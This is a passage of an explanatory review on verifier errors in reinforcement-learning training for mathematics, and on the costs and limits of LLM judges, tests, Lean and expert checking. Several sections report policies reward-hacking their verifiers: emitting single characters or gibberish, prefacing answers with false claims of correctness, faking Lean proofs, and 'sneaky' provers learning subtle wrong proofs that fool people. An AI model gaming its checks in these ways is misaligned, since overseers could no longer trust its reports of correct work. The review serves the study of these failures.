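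Huang and colleagues compared rule-based and model-based verifiers in training. They first tested a hybrid, in which a rule-based matcher checks each answer and a small language model rechecks the ones it rejects. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy averaged 55.0 on six mathematical benchmarks when trained with the matcher alone and 57.3 when trained with the hybrid. Longer training did not close the gap, so the matcher's false negatives did more than slow learning. If a matcher always rejects correct answers written in a certain form, the policy gets no reward for solving those problems unless it learns to write the answers differently.

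Training the small language model to verify answers raised its precision on a fixed test set from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But in reinforcement learning with this verifier, the policy's reward suddenly rose after about 450 steps, while its accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to get credit by writing a single character such as "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. Even the best version from this run averaged only 55.6.

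The more accurate verifier was therefore worse for training, and in some ways it was easier to fool. Misleading openings, such as an assurance that the answer was correct, fooled the small model 21.7% of the time before the extra training and 35.0% afterwards. The original version also had many weaknesses, but the policy never exploited them. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find them, in which case a stronger one might.

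A different type of language-model verifier gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and its scores stayed close to GPT-4o's for the whole run. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. But this verifier had twice as many parameters as the one that failed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. It also had only a final answer to check, and a judge that has to assess a long proof may need to reason to find the error.

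Similar failures have occurred with rubrics and with Lean. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak rubric judge's mistakes grew during training, and LongCat-Flash-Prover learned to fake Lean proofs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026) compared training on deliberately weakened verifiers with control runs that used an exact reward. One verifier that accepted too readily lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment, and a second, built differently, did more harm.

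A policy does not always learn to exploit a systematic verifier error. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Zhang trained a policy on the MBPP programming problems using the original tests, which pass some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on other problems changed by only 0.20. The wrong passes did not become more common over 800 steps, probably because each gap in the tests was specific to one problem, so the policy had no general trick to learn.

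### Two camps

Several teams have concluded that training tolerates a lot of verifier error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP. They chose groups of responses at random and swapped pass and fail for every test result in those groups. With 20% of groups swapped, the model's average score late in training was within one point of the 89.0 it reached without errors, and with 30% it was within about two points. The runs varied enough that the real loss at 20% could be almost three points.

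Reversing the scores of a whole group does unusually little harm in GRPO. It changes the sign of every advantage but not its size, so if it happens 20% of the time, the expected advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one and still has the correct sign. When Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups at a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 90.0 to 89.1, compared with 86.4 when they reversed the results of individual responses at the same rate.

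They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, each from a single run. The smaller judge still helped, since the untrained model scored 48.7, but it was not good enough by ordinary standards.

Plesner, two colleagues from that study and a fourth researcher later wrote *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. It covers medical, legal and financial tasks with rubrics, so it offers only indirect evidence about mathematics. The team trained policies with a range of judges, then scored those policies with three frontier models. Some cheap judges worked almost as well as the best one. Averaged over all tasks, a policy trained with Google's Gemma 4 26B scored within 0.01 of the best available choice, on a scale where a perfect response gets 1.

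The paper's detailed results are less reassuring than its title. A very weak judge left a 1.7-billion-parameter policy worse than before training. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models about equally well, each with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.76. Training an 8-billion-parameter policy with Gemma as the judge worked well, but training the same policy with Qwen3 8B as the judge left it worse than before training. In that run, the judge and the policy started as the same model, so the judge may have been especially lenient towards the policy's mistakes.

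*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenges a well-known result by Shao and colleagues, who trained a Qwen model on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong and found that it did almost as well as with correct keys. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the "wrong" answers and found that eight were right. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the dataset. Training on the remaining answers gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box.

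The harm grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. GRPO variants designed for noisy rewards did not help. Zhu and Kang also found losses of 5 to 12 points on a database-query task where human annotators had made the mistakes.

These wrong keys differ from random errors in two ways. They came from a model of the same kind as the policy, so the policy was likely to give the same wrong answers. They also cause the same error every time the problem comes up, because the matcher always rejects the right answer and accepts a common wrong one. J is therefore negative for that problem, even if it is positive for the dataset as a whole.

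### Which disagreements remain

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the conflict between studies comes from testing different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues studied random reversals, while Zhu and Kang studied wrong answers that the model already tended to give. One study reported a collapse when the verifier gave the opposite score on half of the questions, but the policy had only failed to learn, as the theory predicts when J is zero. Another found that random errors reduced performance by up to 30.7 points, but it used a fixed amount of training, a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a version of the algorithm without the usual cap on each update. Rad and colleagues' theory doesn't guarantee full recovery under those conditions.

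The survey's broader conclusion is that random errors mostly slow learning, exploitable false positives cause a plateau or a collapse, and systematic errors that the policy can't exploit do gradual or limited harm. This fits the evidence well but is harder to apply in advance, because a developer often learns that an error is exploitable only when a policy exploits it.

Some results fit the theory less well. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Researchers disagree about whether to choose the verifier with the highest precision or the one with the highest J. The example with the accepted phrase suggests that neither number is enough,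 because both are averages over the solutions the policy writes now rather than the ones it will write after training.

Researchers also disagree about why rewards that carry no information can improve a model. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers attribute the gains to how GRPO limits its updates, or to the model's general strength.

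Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model. A finding that training tolerates errors may therefore partly describe Qwen models, some of which seem to improve on familiar benchmarks under almost any reward. The reliance on Qwen could also make errors look more harmful than they are for other models. In one experiment, researchers first trained six models on examples of which 1.2% contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

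The studies of exploitable errors seem the better guide when a language model grades the proofs. A judge that passes circular arguments and appeals to symmetry makes systematic mistakes, and the model being trained can produce either kind of argument on any problem.

### What the training record cannot show

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer cannot detect such a problem from the training data without further information about which solutions are correct. Suppose that in one case every proof the verifier passes is valid, and in another some of them are wrong. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases, training goes the same way and leaves the same record, so no program that reads only that record can distinguish them.

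A rising reward does not show whether a policy is writing more valid proofs. Suppose the verifier passes 40% of the policy's proofs at first and 60% later, while the share of passed proofs that are wrong grows from 25% to 60%. The reward has risen by half, but the share of all proofs that are valid and pass has fallen from 30% to 24%.

Moya and colleagues identify two factors that change how often the model bluffs. The first is the share of passed solutions that are wrong. The larger that share, the more those solutions influence the next update. The second is how valid proofs differ from rejected ones. If valid proofs are more polished than rejected ones, and bluffs that pass the verifier are more polished still, an update towards valid proofs also makes those bluffs more likely. This second factor can also make bluffs rarer.

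Developers notice some failures, such as LongCat's sudden surge, because they know things that are not in the record, including how fast real progress usually is.

To counter verifier errors, Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted solutions and use the results to correct the training update. A strong enough correction makes the model less likely to produce wrong solutions that the verifier accepts and more likely to produce correct ones. In their language-model experiment, ordinary training raised the reward while correctness fell, and the audits reversed the decline. The method relies on accurate audits, which usually require an expert for research-level proofs.

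Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler approach of replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. When the fault caused only a plateau, using the perfect verifier on every tenth step was mostly enough to restore progress. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it on every second step. In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

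### Training a model to fool its verifier

In a prover-verifier game, the verifier learns along with the policy, whereas an ordinary judge stays the same while the policy learns to satisfy it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an OpenAI experiment with this method on school-level word problems, using models from the GPT-4 family.

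The team trained two models, a prover that wrote solutions and a smaller verifier that judged them. In its "helpful" role, the prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The team used an answer key to determine which solutions were correct. After each round, they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from all the earlier rounds, and then trained the prover against the new verifier.

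The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds of training, and people with limited time to check the solutions became more accurate at judging the helpful ones. But the flaws in the sneaky solutions became subtler, and people became worse at judging those solutions, even though the prover had been trained to fool only a small model.

RLVR with an LLM judge and no answer key mixes the two roles, because it rewards the policy for being convincing, whether or not it is right. This may encourage clear and correct proofs on problems the policy can solve. When it can't solve a problem, though, only a convincing wrong proof earns a reward, so the policy gets much the same training as the sneaky prover.

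The game's helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, although that model's solutions were harder for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) is a later attempt to reduce it. DeepSeekMath-V2's training also keeps improving the verifier, but it has no sneaky prover.

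More recent work suggests that a stronger judge may not be enough to stop a policy from learning to deceive. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Liu and colleagues of tasks without a checkable answer. Policies exploited every judge that gave its verdict without reasoning, whatever its size. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first got better scores from the stronger model used for evaluation, but they had learned to write responses that fooled that model too. One policy won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark this way. A developer who relies on a second language model to check training could therefore miss the problem.

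## What each verifier costs and what it can cover

An expert can catch errors that a second language model misses, but expert time is scarce and expensive. An answer matcher costs almost nothing to run, but it checks only the last line of a solution.

### Experts and judges

Experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading proofs for QEDBench, or about 45 minutes per proof if they graded all 1,360. At an assumed $100 an hour, each proof would cost about $75 to grade. Research-level proofs take much longer. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that several mathematicians had been checking Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap.

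Judges cost much less. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists prices for these models of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a judge reads 5,000 tokens (the problem, the proof and a marking scheme) and writes 10,000, most of them reasoning. The call costs $0.04 + $0.40 = $0.44. At that price, the 12 calls per proof in Naik and colleagues' combined method would cost $5.28.

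These small sums add up in training. If each update requires marking 4,000 solutions with one such call each, an update costs $1,760 and 500 updates cost $880,000. This is one reason developers often train against small open models, even though small judges pass more wrong proofs.

Another way to save computing time is to use a model only where a simple program is likely to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. In the same study, having a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier recheck only the rejected answers raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. The hybrid that Huang and colleagues tested gained 2.3 points and added 25.7% to the training time. The experiments used different set-ups, so the difference in added time may have little to do with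 the methods.

A more accurate verifier doesn't always produce a much better model. Gupta and Joshi cite one that was far more accurate than a standard matcher but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. The study of the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier didn't report how often it accepted wrong answers.

### Checking a Lean proof and writing one

Lean can check a short proof quickly. In July 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, received a 12-page AI-generated answer to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's in algebraic geometry. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on Buzzard's blog Xena, describes how he refused to read it and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later the sender returned with 1,076 lines that Claude Fable had written. Buzzard needed less than five minutes on a laptop to confirm that the statement used only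 concepts from Mathlib, that it was the right statement, and that the proof compiled.

Checking large proofs takes powerful computers. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Even on that machine, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib (Xena, *FLT*, 2026).

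Rechecking finished proof objects can be quicker because the computer doesn't have to rerun the tactics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the independent kernel nanoda checked the full exported proof in about 28 minutes.

Writing the formal proof takes most of the effort. A paper can cite a known theorem in one line, but a Lean proof can do the same only if the library already contains the theorem. Otherwise, somebody must first formalize the theorem and everything it depends on that the library lacks.

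The unit distance problem shows how much work formalizing a proof's cited results can add. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved his conjectured answer. The written proof was only 18 pages because the model could cite a theorem of number theory whose own proof takes more than 100 pages. By 26 May the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the new part, showing that the cited theorem implies the counterexample. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete version that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. OpenAI's model Sol wrote it in three weeks with Alexeev's guidance. It has 1.2 million lines, more than half as many as Mathlib, which took nine years to write.

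Logical Intelligence's version, which assumes the cited theorem instead of proving it in Lean, is a sensible compromise when money is short. Lean checks the new argument, and the reader trusts the cited theorem, as readers of papers do anyway. Someone still has to check that the assumed theorem matches the published one.

The Fermat project gives a rough price for writing Lean. Anthropic's agents produced about six billion output tokens for 13 million lines, or about 460 tokens per line. At $40 per million output tokens, the whole proof would cost about $240,000. At the same rate, 1.2 million lines would cost about $22,000 and Buzzard's 1,076 lines about $20. These estimates leave out input tokens, which could add a lot because agents keep rereading their files.

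The table compares the verifiers, using these estimates.

| Verifier | What it checks | Typical cost | Mathematics it can handle | Which way it errs | Who must still look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer | Almost nothing | Problems with a short answer | Mostly rejects right answers | A reader, if the reasoning matters |
| Unit tests and numerical checks | Results at chosen inputs | Usually seconds of computing | Programs, formulas and constructions | Mostly accept wrong results | Somebody who knows which cases the tests leave out |
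| LLM judge | The written argument | About $0.44 per call | Any written proof | Mostly passes wrong proofs | An expert, if an error would matter |
| Rubric grader | The listed criteria | One or more judge calls, plus a rubric for each problem | Problems with a known solution | Mostly gives too many marks | The rubric's author, and a reader for a sample of solutions |
| Lean | A formal proof of a formal statement | Minutes to many hours to check, about $20 to $240,000 to write | Anything somebody can state and prove from the library | Gives no credit to valid proofs that nobody has formalized, and accepts proofs of misstated problems | Somebody who knows Lean and the subject, to read the statement |
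| Expert | The argument and its significance | About $75 for a coursework proof, far more for research | The expert's own field | Can miss errors in long proofs | A second expert, for important results |

### FrontierMath Erdős

Finding a new proof and also formalizing it is harder still. In September 2026 Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved problems that Thomas Bloom chose for their significance and difficulty. Each AI system got one attempt per problem, with $300 of compute and up to 72 hours of working time. A problem counted as solved only if the system produced a Lean proof or disproof that passed Comparator.

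Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, which don't count towards its score. This raised the number of problems solved to five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The 14 successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each and less than $5,500 in total, so more than 97% of the money went on attempts that failed.

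Some of the failures may have been due to budget or luck. Every successful attempt at the three additional problems cost more than $300, so all would have exceeded the benchmark's limit. The model solved two of those problems in only one of three attempts each. A score based on one attempt per problem can therefore easily miss a solution the model is able to find.

Epoch AI chose Lean because grading research proofs by hand takes too much work. The benchmark therefore gives no credit for a correct proof in prose. A model that finds the right approach but exhausts its budget while formalizing it scores the same as a model that finds nothing. At the rate estimated from the Fermat project, the 1.2 million lines for the unit distance result would cost more than 70 times the $300 budget. If that problem had been in the benchmark, a model could have found the 18-page disproof and still scored zero.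 GPT-6 Astra's 3% score therefore measures what it can discover and formalize for $300, which may be much less than what it can discover.

Requiring Lean also doesn't remove the need to check the statements. Fifty of them came from Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, and an AI system wrote the other 18. Epoch AI describes those 18 as fairly simple, but its staff are not Lean experts and were seeking further review.

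### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Many famous theorems used to be impractical to check formally because formalizing the background theory took too much time and money. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard had begun a project to formalize a proof, with £1 million of public funding over five years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced a complete Lean proof in 11 days.

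The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They made progress after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others. It also keeps a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents can find and reuse one another's work. The only mathematical advice from people was occasional instructions from Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, such as which major theorem to finish soon.

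The statement was easy to check because Mathlib already had one to compare it with. Anthropic's comparison tool confirmed that the two statements matched, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Buzzard later compiled the code and ran Comparator on it.

Fermat's Last Theorem would have been easy to misstate in Lean. Xena gives a version that looks right but lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so this version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

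Checking that the final statement matches the intended theorem doesn't show what the rest of the code proves. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had one AI agent compare selected intermediate results with the original papers and a second agent challenge its findings. Some of the Lean results covered only the special curves the proof needs, while the papers proved something more general. Asher found no mathematical error among the differences, but a reader can't assume that the project verified the general theorems in those papers.

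The time needed is falling quickly. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model reproduced a formal proof of the theorem with general tools rather than a special platform for mathematics. Formalizing the theorem took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model. Smaller projects no longer need a laboratory's budget. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes).

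### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished a larger project, on the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite groups, somewhat as primes are for whole numbers. The classification theorem lists all of them, in several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

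Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. People had a larger role than in the Fermat project. They gave the agents an initial blueprint, and the project's website credits 31 contributors.

Most of the errors in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. But Axiom singled out 34 more serious departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. According to *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026), the published proof was wrong, but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it by another route. Expert readers had therefore accepted a wrong argument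 in one of the most important proofs of the twentieth century.

The statement was much harder to check than Fermat's because Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups. The essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, according to Xena. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it.

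This evidence rules out some mistakes better than others. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a real one, and the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false. But if a definition were too broad, the claim would only become easier to prove, so somebody still has to read the definitions to check that none of them is too broad.

The Riemann hypothesis needed less work of this kind because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, so the community could concentrate on the proof. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within about a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several kernels accepted the proof.

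### What remains hard to formalize

Mathlib is strong in algebra but has large gaps in areas such as differential geometry and partial differential equations. Where it has gaps, even stating a theorem can require a lot of new code. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

Some of these gaps are closing. In November 2026 Axiom released a formal version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on the foundations of modern algebraic geometry. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, the formal version has 16 million lines, and others can import its definitions and theorems into their own proofs. Once a theorem is in such a library, later authors can cite it in a formal proof with almost as little work as in a paper.

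A paper that comes with Lean code may still lack a formal proof of its main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena examined the 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw it listed beside the paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

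Lean also can't check whether a bound is "useful" or a generalization is "interesting" until someone defines those words precisely enough to state a theorem. In applied mathematics, Lean can verify that an epidemic dies out under a given set of equations, but not that people mix in the way the equations assume. An LLM judge can comment on such definitions and assumptions, but its errors there are hard to measure because experts may disagree about the right answer.

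Lean also doesn't check whether a proof explains anything. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) accept OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations as correct but call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only if people can learn from it or build on it. In February 2026 a company produced AI-generated code for a sphere-packing project, and the original team found it easier to start again than to clean up the code. Buzzard is continuing the Fermat project because it also includes additions to Mathlib and a guide that lets people explore the modern proof.

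### Which check to run first

Because the verifiers make different mistakes, a developer can use an expensive one to recheck the verdicts that a cheap one tends to get wrong. An answer matcher's rejections are the verdicts to recheck. LLM judges err mostly in what they pass, so developers usually let them discard what they can and send the rest to experts.

Suppose a mathematician has 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct. A judge costs $0.44 per call and has GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates from QEDBench, so it passes 91% of correct proofs and 38% of wrong ones. A second judge reads only the proofs that the first one passes. It has the same error rates, and its errors correlate with the first judge's at 0.391, the value Kohli measured. An expert costs $75 per proof and makes no mistakes.

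| Procedure | Proofs experts read | Total cost | Correct proofs found | Cost per correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 1,000 | $75,000 | 100 | $750 |
| One judge, then experts | 433 | $32,915 | 91 | $362 |
| Two judges, then experts | 299 | $23,056 | 86 | $268 |

The second judge adds $191 in calls and saves 134 expert readings, but it also loses five more correct proofs. The net saving is about $2,000 per correct proof lost. That is worthwhile for routine training data, but not for a search that might turn up a solution to a famous problem.

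Running the cheapest check first isn't always best. Suppose a proof must pass two checks. Check A costs a and rejects a share α of all the proofs, while check B costs b and rejects a share β. Running A first costs a + (1 − α)b per proof on average, and running B first costs b + (1 − β)a. A should therefore go first when

a/α < b/β,

that is, when it costs less per rejection. The judge in the example rejects 56.7% of the proofs, so each rejection costs about $0.78, compared with about $83 for the expert. But a $0.05 check that rejects only 1% of proofs costs $5 per rejection, so it belongs after the judge. The order affects only the cost, because a proof has to pass both checks either way.

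Formalization usually comes late because it is expensive. A $300 attempt on each of the 299 proofs that pass both judges would cost $89,700, more than having experts read all 1,000. But if a research proof would take an expert a 40-hour week to check, at a cost of $4,000, a $300 formalization attempt pays for itself if it succeeds more than about 7.5% of the time, ignoring the time needed to check the statement. If the attempt fails, the proof should still go to the expert.

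A filter at the start can also reject correct proofs without anyone noticing, because nobody reads the proofs it rejects. In the example, only nine of the first judge's 567 rejections are correct proofs, so an expert who read 30 of the rejections at random would have about a 38% chance of finding at least one correct proof. Running the judge on 100 similar proofs that experts have already accepted is cheaper, at $44, and directly estimates the share of correct proofs the filter rejects.
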